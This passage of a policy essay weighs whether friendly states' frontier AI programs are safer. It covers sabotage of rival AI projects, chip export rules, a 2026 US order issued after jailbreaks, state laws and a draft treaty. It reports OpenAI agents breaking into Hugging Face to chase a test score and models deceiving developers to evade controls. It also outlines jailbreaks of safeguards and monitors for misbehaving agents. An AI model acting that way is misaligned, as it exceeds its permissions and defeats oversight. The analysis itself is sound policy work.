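Next, the leader uses its AI to develop weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In "subnuclear dominance", a state could shut down another's infrastructure or defeat its conventional forces, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. In a "strategic monopoly", it could also find the other side's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles they fired. A patron whose friend held such a monopoly could rely only on the friend's goodwill. The friend's promises wouldn't help much, because the usual pressure on states to keep them would no longer work.

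There are good reasons for doubt. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that states could defeat such schemes with countermeasures, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that governments can keep nuclear command systems physically disconnected from other networks. An attempt to disable every missile at once would probably miss some, and dozens of surviving warheads are enough to deter almost anyone. Spies may also steal the leader's methods or weights before the lead becomes decisive.

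Delaney also distinguishes between a decisive advantage and an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win a confrontation but might still suffer heavy losses, while a state with an overwhelming advantage could get its way with almost no losses. The risk of heavy losses might leave a friendly government with no interest in using a decisive advantage against its patron. An overwhelming advantage removes that restraint, and the patron would also have to trust every later government that inherited it.

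Unlike theft or a loss of control, this danger depends on who the owner is. Trust matters more here than it ever did with nuclear weapons, and a patron that trusted the wrong government would have no way to recover. But France or South Korea would have to pass the American companies before gaining a lead of this size, and neither is close to doing so.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, before it succeeds. Under their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no developer dares to try because each expects to be sabotaged. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation, and they recommend keeping it stable.

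The sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with spying on the rival's developers. A state could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, in ways that look like ordinary faults. Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants would come next, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because it expects retaliation. But MAIM works by prevention, which makes it closer to the raids on Iraqi and Syrian reactors than to the Cold War standoff.

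Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, using China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. It must then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. And the United States must back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the ones before it, and multiplies them:

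0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

That leaves about one chance in four that sabotage, or the threat of it, will really slow the leader down.

### Would allies sabotage each other?

The theory gives a state two reasons to attack. It may fear that another state will control a superintelligence, or that the other state will lose control of one. Friendliness reduces only the first fear, so friends are not exempt, although the original paper suggests they are by speaking of rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the second reason in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that if a state began a recursion, even its allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned.

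So the logic covers allies, at least once a project gets that far, though the methods would probably differ. Washington stopped South Korea's nuclear weapons program in the 1970s by threatening the alliance, and it could put similar pressure on a Korean AI program without hacking anyone. States resort to sabotage when they lack such leverage. In 2030, for example, France would have much less leverage over an American attempt at recursive self-improvement than Washington would have over a French one.

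A friend's project could also draw its patron into a conflict if a rival sabotaged it. If China believed that a laboratory in Seoul had begun a recursion, it would have as much reason to attack as if the laboratory were in California. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so its data centres would depend on the American guarantee for protection. By accepting the Korean program, Washington may be promising to defend it, much as Dalton warned that a nuclear-armed Japan could pull the United States into a war with China.

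MAIM also conflicts with the advice to secure model weights, because it works only while rivals can see into a project and damage it. Delaney concludes that a government that prefers MAIM to a race should not aim for SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection against terrorists and insiders but think keeping out a superpower is implausible. A patron that helps an ally secure its weights would therefore make theft less likely but weaken deterrence.

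### Can anyone see the red line?

A saboteur has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why this would be hard. Chips and data centres are visible, but progress can also come from better algorithms. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had taken comparatively little computing to train. Progress could be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread across many companies and sites. Spying can itself set off a crisis, especially since an operation that monitors a rival can also steal its secrets.

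False alarms are a serious problem when the real thing is rare. Suppose that one project in 50 is actually attempting a recursion, that spies correctly flag 90 percent of those, and that they wrongly flag 5 percent of the others. Then the chance that a flagged project is real is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27,

so nearly three out of four alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but each ordinary project that a great power accepts adds another chance of a false alarm, however friendly its owner is.

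Other critics doubt there is a clear line to watch. Delaney thinks a developer could raise its computing and automation a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND ask why the threat would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its program loses the same thing as one whose program is destroyed.

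Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They do name a red line, fully autonomous AI research by a large fleet of AI systems, and cite projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. The United States has never defined how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Small acts of sabotage could signal that a developer had gone too far, and inspections could eventually replace much of the spying. They answer Rehman that even a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection or choose less alarming methods.

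Vague threats can work, but the start of a recursion may not be as obvious as a power cut. METR has unusually good access to Anthropic, and its evidence that AI was doubling the pace there reached the public in a heavily redacted study. A foreign agency would have to decide with less information whether a company had moved from AI-assisted research to research without people. An ally's project is easier to watch, since the patron can ask for inspections as a condition of its help. To keep China from attacking, an inspection agreement would also have to include China.

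### Chips as a brake

The best objection to this argument is that friendly newcomers cannot catch up. Winter-Levy finds that the United States and China hold a large share of the world's computing power, top researchers and investment in AI. Mistral trained its Large 4 on 3,800 GPUs, and 10,000 newer ones are planned for South Korea. xAI had roughly 200,000 at one site in Memphis in 2025. Even if each new Korean chip did the work of ten of xAI's, South Korea's program would, two years later, have only half the computing power that site had in 2025.

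Computing power also limits what a newcomer could do with an equally good model. Delaney doubts that China could compete with the United States even if both had the same models, because China could run fewer copies. South Korea and France would be much further behind. If recursive self-improvement needs thousands of AI researchers running around the clock, plus chips for their experiments, a small program that discovered the method first would probably lack the computing power to use it.

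Washington can refuse to sell more chips, since both countries buy them from Nvidia. Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If frontier computing keeps doubling every year, an entrant whose supply stops will have an eighth of its former share after three years. A patron has no comparable leverage over an ally that has already built its bombs, because warheads do not become useless when the ally's rivals build more.

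This objection answers the fear that a friendly state could become stronger than its patron, at least for any entrant now foreseeable. It would fail if someone found a way to get much more capability from much less computing power, as DeepSeek did on a small scale. It would also weaken if several middle powers pooled their chips, as some governments are considering.

A shortage of chips does much less to reduce the other risks, because an entrant can become dangerous without catching up. If it stays nine months behind, it will be able to do by October 2028 whatever the American companies can do that January. A shortage makes the lag longer, and for a few years that may be all a patron needs. But OpenAI expects many developers to match its July agents soon, and any of them could lose control of such models without having frontier computing.

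Withholding chips would also take effect slowly. The chips an entrant already has keep working for years, so an embargo would not immediately stop a training run that alarmed Washington. It could also hurt the United States, which relies on foreign suppliers. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's processors need. The Dutch company ASML, which became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Winter-Levy advises middle powers to seek this kind of position in the supply chain so that the United States will hesitate to cut them off. If they succeed, the threat of withholding chips will restrain them less.

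Hendrycks and colleagues propose a faster way for a patron to stop an ally's AI program. New firmware could make chips report their location and require regular permission from the supplier to keep running, much as a phone's owner can disable it after a theft. The patron could then stop the program within days, without bombing. But South Korea started building its own model partly because it feared losing access to American ones, and this plan would require it to accept chips that the United States could switch off. The United States would have to insist on that condition before delivering the first 10,000 chips.

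## Do governments sort AI developers by friendship or by risk?

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control which countries could buy AI chips, and on what terms, by issuing a rule that divided them into three groups. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies from its limits on chip purchases, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. It capped sales to about 120 other countries and barred sales to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

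If Washington had sorted countries by friendship alone, it would have exempted more of them. The capped group included 19 of NATO's 32 members, such as Poland, along with Israel and India, whose nuclear arsenals Washington had tolerated. One likely reason is that officials feared dealers would resell or smuggle chips to China, which can happen even in a country whose government is loyal to the United States. A capped country could double its allowance by agreeing with Washington to adopt export and security rules similar to those of the United States.

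The caps were loose enough for a country to become a serious AI developer. Without any special agreement, a capped country could buy the equivalent of 50,000 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time) by the end of 2027. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 GPUs. Even if each was as powerful as four H100s, the cap allowed about three times as much computing power.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the rule would also have imposed the first American export controls on model weights. These would have covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, except those weaker than the best open model. Officials evidently saw little point in restricting a model when rivals could download a better one.

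Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and, according to Steptoe, undermined diplomatic relations.

### Chips for the Gulf

President Trump was in the Gulf that week, announcing chip and data-centre deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had been in the capped group. The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi that may eventually use five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the ruling family, is building it with American partners. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company. A GB300 has at least twice the computing power of an H100, so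 each company's allotment was larger than the old rule's basic cap for a whole country.

The approvals required both companies to meet strict security and reporting standards. The Emirates had also promised to bring its rules closer to American ones to prevent the diversion of American technology, and American companies are to run many of the data centres. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. All these conditions address leaks to China. Nobody in Washington seems to have worried much that the Emirates itself would use the chips against the United States.

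Between January and November 2025, the administration in Washington changed, and so did what the two Gulf states offered it, including promises of very large investments in the United States. Neither state became a closer friend in that time. The exemption for India's nuclear trade came about in a similar way. In both cases the buyer's friendliness made a deal possible, but the size of the deal depended on commercial and strategic interests.

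### Eighteen days in June

The United States then showed how it would treat allies when the technology itself alarmed it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their own systems. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that on 2 June it extended the program to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose organisations whose software many people depend on, and each had to meet security requirements first. Friendship also mattered, since Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes a report that the countries were friendly to the United States and included France, India, Japan and South Korea.

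A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in the program.

Testers soon got past some of Fable's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are usually requests phrased in an unexpected way. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute built one within a few hours and made it work for some longer tasks after two more days. Amazon's researchers found another, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly called the Treasury secretary about it. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable and that he had declined.

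On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that, according to Axios' *Scoop*, required a licence before the company could supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States. The order made no exception for allies, so Anthropic needed a licence to supply a British hospital just as it did to supply a Chinese company. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

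Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it most likely rested on a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers who might be involved in weapons work, but had never used one to cut off every foreigner.

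### The reasons for the order

An administration official gave Axios two reasons: another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, and the government wanted the model locked down until it had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Both reasons concern what the model could do and how well American computers could withstand it, rather than what Britain or Japan intended.

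Even a perfectly loyal ally adds to the first danger, because outsiders could get in through its employees, contractors or passwords. If each of 200 organisations had a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 87 percent. The 1 percent is invented, but outsiders had already got into Mythos Preview that spring through contractors at data-labelling firms.

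Nationality was nevertheless a strange place to draw the line, because a jailbreak works for anyone who types it, including an American criminal. A government concerned only with risk would have withdrawn the model from Americans as well. Americans did lose access, but only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The order treated all foreigners alike but still favoured Americans, so it ignored friendship while giving some weight to ownership.

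Anthropic also disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, which called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it had uncovered minor and already known. Anthropic later tested weaker models on the case from Amazon's report in which Fable had written code to exploit a flaw. Every model it tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its product, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as nothing new. This evidence suggests that the order took a tool away from allied hospitals and power companies but did little to hinder attackers.

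Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme hawkishness about security.

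The government's treatment of OpenAI makes it less likely that punishment is the full explanation. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI, again for security reasons, to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The dispute with Anthropic may have made the first order harsher, but it cannot explain why the government approached a competitor two weeks later.

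The government relaxed its order in stages. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Mythos's foreign partners kept waiting while Anthropic negotiated their access with the government.

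In those 18 days, Anthropic added a filter, government testers examined it, and federal agencies had some time to prepare, but no ally became more trustworthy. This supports the view that officials were responding mainly to the technology, although they let their own citizens back in before their allies.

### Holding models back from British testers

That September, the US government made a similar decision about Britain, a very close ally. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld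 Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

Unlike an ordinary customer, the institute looks for dangers in the models it receives. Its staff had found a way round Fable's safeguards within hours that June. Keeping the institute out removed one possible source of leaks, but also a chance to catch faults before release. If American testers missed a fault that the British would have found, every country using the model would be worse off.

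By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a report in the Telegraph. American developers could again give the British early access. The report included no official reason for the change, so it could reflect a judgement about safety, pressure from London or the end of the period that American agencies wanted for their own preparations.

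The government has taken more of these decisions itself. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a report that both companies now need approval for the partners who get early access to their strongest models, although the White House calls the arrangement voluntary. Under a separate process discussed in August, the government would review advanced models before release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) says that this would apply only to closed models. Those are easier for Washington to control, but the exemption for open models is hard to justify by risk because they can't be withdrawn after publication.

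### How the allies reacted

The European Commission responded mildly to the June order. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that powerful models created cybersecurity problems but said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. In France, the right-wing politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the order a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral.

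By July the complaint had reached NATO. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European governments that wanted access to the American models for defence while building their own military AI. The alliance's formal agenda barely mentioned the subject.

Restricting access to protect American systems thus gave allies a stronger reason to develop frontier AI themselves. A U.S. measure against one dangerous model could therefore lead to several more developers, each with employees who might be bribed and AI agents it might lose control of.

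But a country that wants independence still needs chips. *Locked in*, published in November 2026 by the British think tank IPPR, concludes that Britain is unlikely to control an essential part of the AI supply chain alone. It recommends managing dependence on American models by pooling strengths with other middle powers. Winter-Levy thinks the danger of being cut off depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington will have the means and motive to restrict access, and allies may press for a tiered system that gives their government agencies access. If open models stay close behind, being cut off will matter much less.

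### Access is not development

The June order is weaker evidence about how governments treat allies' AI programs than it may seem. It concerned who could use an American model. Washington stopped that use with a letter to a company in San Francisco, but stopping a French training run would mean putting pressure on France. A government might refuse to share its best model with an ally and still be content to let the ally build one, much as the United States long refused to share nuclear designs with Britain but did not try to destroy the British program.

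But officials who wouldn't trust the security of a Korean bank's account may object even more to a Korean laboratory that holds its own weights. The June episode doesn't show how Washington would react, because no friendly state had a model that alarmed US officials.

The chip rule is more relevant, since developers need chips to train models. It would have let France and South Korea build AI with few restrictions. But the Trump administration dropped it before anyone had to comply, and later relaxed its controls on selling advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that this was hard to reconcile with stopping Fable. A foreign state's friendliness doesn't explain either the chip sales or the Fable order well. During the 18 days of the June order, a company in London could not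 use Fable, while the US government was prepared to license powerful chips to companies in Shanghai.

### Laws that apply by size

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It applies equally to developers from California, France or China, though California will find it hard to enforce against a company with no business in the state.

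New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and uses the same revenue threshold, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold. Illinois passed a comparable law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

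These laws target dangers that a friendly owner's good intentions can't remove. California's definition of a critical incident includes loss of control and theft of weights, but only if someone dies or is injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt. If a foreign spy copied a company's best model and nobody got hurt, the company wouldn't have to report it under this definition.

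The laws also miss small developers and models trained with less computation. By the earlier estimate, Mistral used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Large 4, a fifth of California's threshold. A company that distils a stronger model may need even fewer calculations. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ would catch Large 4, so the ally's own law is stricter on this point than the American ones.

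### A treaty that would bind everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods, has drafted the most sweeping alternative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban every party from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller training runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI.

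In this view, friendly countries would get no exemption, because an unaligned superintelligence is equally dangerous whoever builds it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. That developer could be in France or South Korea, so a treaty that allowed only friendly countries to continue would change only who built superintelligence first.

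Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly through chips. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones, and allow groups larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) only in monitored buildings. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which get more capability from the same number of calculations. Governments would check for this research through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

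The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their bombs, whereas this draft treaty would stop even the United States and China from building superintelligence. Its members would still not be equal, because the two superpowers would be the first members of its governing council and could decide whether to admit others. Scher and colleagues expect reluctant states to join for benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, or because of sanctions if the benefits are not enough.

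Scher and colleagues admit that a treaty would have major drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They also acknowledge that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist. Whether the drawbacks are acceptable depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent, a figure they cite as common among experts, has far more reason to accept them than someone who expects ordinary security measures to keep AI under control.

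### What each approach would catch

South Korea's planned program shows how different the thresholds are. The time needed for a training run is

time = calculations / (number of chips × calculations per chip per second).

Suppose that each of its 10,000 new GPUs does 5 × 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, which is only a guess. Together they would reach California's threshold in about 23 days and the draft treaty's limit in less than six hours.

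| Approach | What decides the treatment | Mistral Large 4 | South Korea's 2027 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered chip rule | The buyer's country | Exempt | Exempt |
| June 2026 order | The user's nationality | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's law | Training size and revenue | Probably too small | Covered after a 23-day run, if revenue is high enough |
| Draft treaty | Training size | About 20 times over the limit | Over the limit within a day |

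OpenAI's loss of control of its agents in July 2026, while testing a research model it never meant to release, is a better test of these policies than a hypothetical incident. Sorting countries by friendship would not have helped, because OpenAI is American, and neither would an order about foreign users. State laws could have made OpenAI describe its precautions in advance and perhaps report the failure, but they would not have required anyone to watch that test. The draft treaty, if already in force, would almost certainly have prevented the training of this model and every other leading model of the past few years.

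The attack on South Korean banks that autumn is harder for all of them to address. The attacker used a DeepSeek model, whose weights anyone can download. A chip ban might have slowed DeepSeek, but the company trained its R1 model with only about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. That is far below California's threshold, though four times the treaty's limit. The treaty would stop DeepSeek from training a successor on that scale but would not remove the copies that already exist.

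Friendship is still a useful way to sort buyers if the main fear is that a hostile army will use the chips. It is easy to apply, since governments already know who their allies are, and it puts almost no burden on exempt allies. But it misses most accidents and leaks among those allies. The Gulf deals may offer a partial remedy, because Washington can make the sale to a friend depend on security standards that it inspects.

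Rules based on size impose the same duties on careless developers whether they are friendly or hostile, and they can exempt small entrants. The burden on allies is modest if the duties are to write plans, report incidents and pay for audits. A friendly company with little money for safety staff will find these duties harder to meet than OpenAI will, but it also has more to gain from having someone check its work.

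The treaty would cover the most AI development and burden allies the most. France would have to stop Mistral from training another model like Large 4, and South Korea would have to cancel or drastically shrink its program. In return, they would no longer fall further behind the United States, and no American company could surprise them with a more powerful model. That bargain might appeal to governments that resented the June order, but they would be accepting it from a council on which only the United States and China initially had seats.

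## When does the owner's friendliness still matter?

The draft treaty would treat a French developer and a Chinese one alike, but many people who work on AI think it matters who the owner is. They expect developers to learn how to make AI systems follow orders, and they think a great deal will then depend on who gives those orders.

### What an obedient AI could do for a bad owner

Dictators need people to read citizens' letters, guard prisons and shoot at crowds, and sometimes those people refuse. On 9 October 1989, security forces in Leipzig, East Germany, stood by while about 70,000 people marched against the government, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. If obedient AI systems did the work of the police and the army, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation, and neither would a small group that wanted to overthrow an elected government.

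Surveillance would also become much cheaper. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and could follow only a fraction of the population closely. An AI model could analyse everyone's conversations. If a person says 16,000 words a day and a model costs half a cent per 750 words, as in RAND's 2024 estimate, analysing everything that person says costs about $39 a year. For a country of 50 million people, that would be about $1.9 billion a year, a little over half of what South Korea's government plans to spend on its frontier program. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost extra, but most people already carry a phone with a microphone.

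A hostile owner could also use AI abroad. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score, and an owner that wanted to shut down another country's power stations could set thousands of similar agents to work on that. The AI would not have to malfunction for any of these harms to occur.

### A lead for democracies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to such dangers in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by proposing an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing the supply of chips, moving quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead for military superiority and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compared this sharing to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025)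 sympathetically describes the plan's last step, in which AI gets information past the censors until the Chinese people themselves bring about democratic reforms.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing for such a lead, but they present the case for it fairly. It assumes that developers can build AGI soon, that whoever controls AGI can dominate every other state, that a country's safety depends on who controls it, and that a competitor is already trying. Each country then faces a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both race than if neither does.

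Racing is no longer the better choice whatever the rival does if it endangers the winner too. Suppose racing lowers a country's payoff by 1.5 because the country may lose control of what it builds in a hurry. Racing alone then brings 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, though racing is still the better reply to a rival that races (0.5 instead of 0). Each country should now hold back if it is confident that the other will. Inspections could provide that confidence even if the two countries aren't friends.

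A lead might also make AI itself safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the danger is greatest in a tight race, when neither side dares to slow down. A developer with a year's lead could stop for six months to fix a misaligned model, while one with a week's lead would probably carry on. If he is right, who leads affects the risk of accidents as well as misuse.

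But a lead helps only if the leader uses some of it for safety, and every capable newcomer shortens it. So this argument supports accepting French and Korean programs only if they join the leader's effort instead of competing with it. In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and finds that democracies have a substantial lead in it. The Netherlands and South Korea already contribute to that lead through ASML's machines and SK Hynix's memory chips, without frontier models of their own.

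Amodei has since become more worried about the democracies themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it was deeply unclear whether our political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. He still wanted to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. But he thought democracies should never use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he feared that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button".

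By September, Amodei also wanted everyone to go more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The first two put checks on owners he regards as friendly. But he still supports the core of the entente, and in November he repeated that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

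*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in Current Affairs, argues that the plan misjudges who is a threat, because a state can be authoritarian at home without endangering anyone else. It points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. The objection is fair but incomplete, because a government that doesn't have to fear voters has one less reason for restraint abroad.

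In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves but doubts that a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, because military power also depends on factories, energy and allies. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban for 20 years and still left Afghanistan to them. Bauschard also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark considers the strategy of racing to build such an AI fundamentally flawed for much the same reason, since no country can win that race if nobody knows how to control the AI.

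The argument for a democratic lead also depends on owners being democratic, which is different from being friendly. The United Arab Emirates, which the United States allows to buy advanced chips, is friendly to Washington but is a federation of monarchies. If its rulers used AI to eavesdrop on everyone in the country, they would not be acting against American interests, so their friendliness to Washington would not protect the people who live there.

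Even if misuse is very severe, friendliness is a less effective safeguard for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, mainly because of theft. In the earlier worked example, friendliness removed 34 percent of the expected harm from an AI program. If deliberate misuse is 100 times as bad as in that example, and a friendly owner still does a tenth as much harm as a hostile one, friendliness removes 57 percent. Most of the remaining harm comes from hostile parties who steal the friendly owner's model, which has a 50 percent chance of happening in the example. If that chance falls to 5 percent, friendliness removes 84 percent. The more harm someone expects from hostile owners, the more reason they have to worry about poor security at a friendly one.

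### Do friends accept more help with safety?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI's risks depend heavily on its builders' choices about how carefully to train a model, how closely to examine it and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a problem for premise 2, which compares owners with the same safeguards. A friendly state may let evaluators in, report its accidents and accept help, while a hostile one may refuse all three.

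If friendliness really did lead to much better control and security, the effect could be very large. In the worked example, a friendly program with those improvements has an expected harm of 2.5, compared with 24 for a hostile program without them. Friendliness and the improvements it brings would then remove about 90 percent of the expected harm, as much as for a nuclear weapon, and step 3 of the argument would fail. For now, though, the leading American companies do not have security that good, so they could not pass it on to anyone.

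Nuclear history gives some idea of how much rivals will help each other with safety. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it held back. According to Hatz's summary of his 2024 study, its decisions depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A state can share a simple safeguard by describing it, but sharing a complicated one requires engineers from both sides to work together, and each side risks exposing its secrets.

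The history of permissive action links, the coded locks on warheads, fits this account. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the new locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy the idea. Later locks were built deep into the warhead, so explaining them could reveal how the rest of the weapon worked. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had refused to share the technology with China for this reason. After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, but withheld the locks for the same reason.

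So the United States offered its main enemy the idea but wouldn't give a partner the hardware. Trust mattered more for complicated work. After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together for years on protecting plutonium and uranium, which would have been unthinkable a decade earlier.

Ding's study also considers what the history implies for "permissive action links for AI". The simplest version might be a rule that starting a powerful model requires codes from two people. A government could easily explain that rule to a rival. A monitor that catches misbehaving agents is more like the later locks, because engineers need detailed records of how a model reasons and where it fails to tune the monitor, and those records could also help a rival build a better model.

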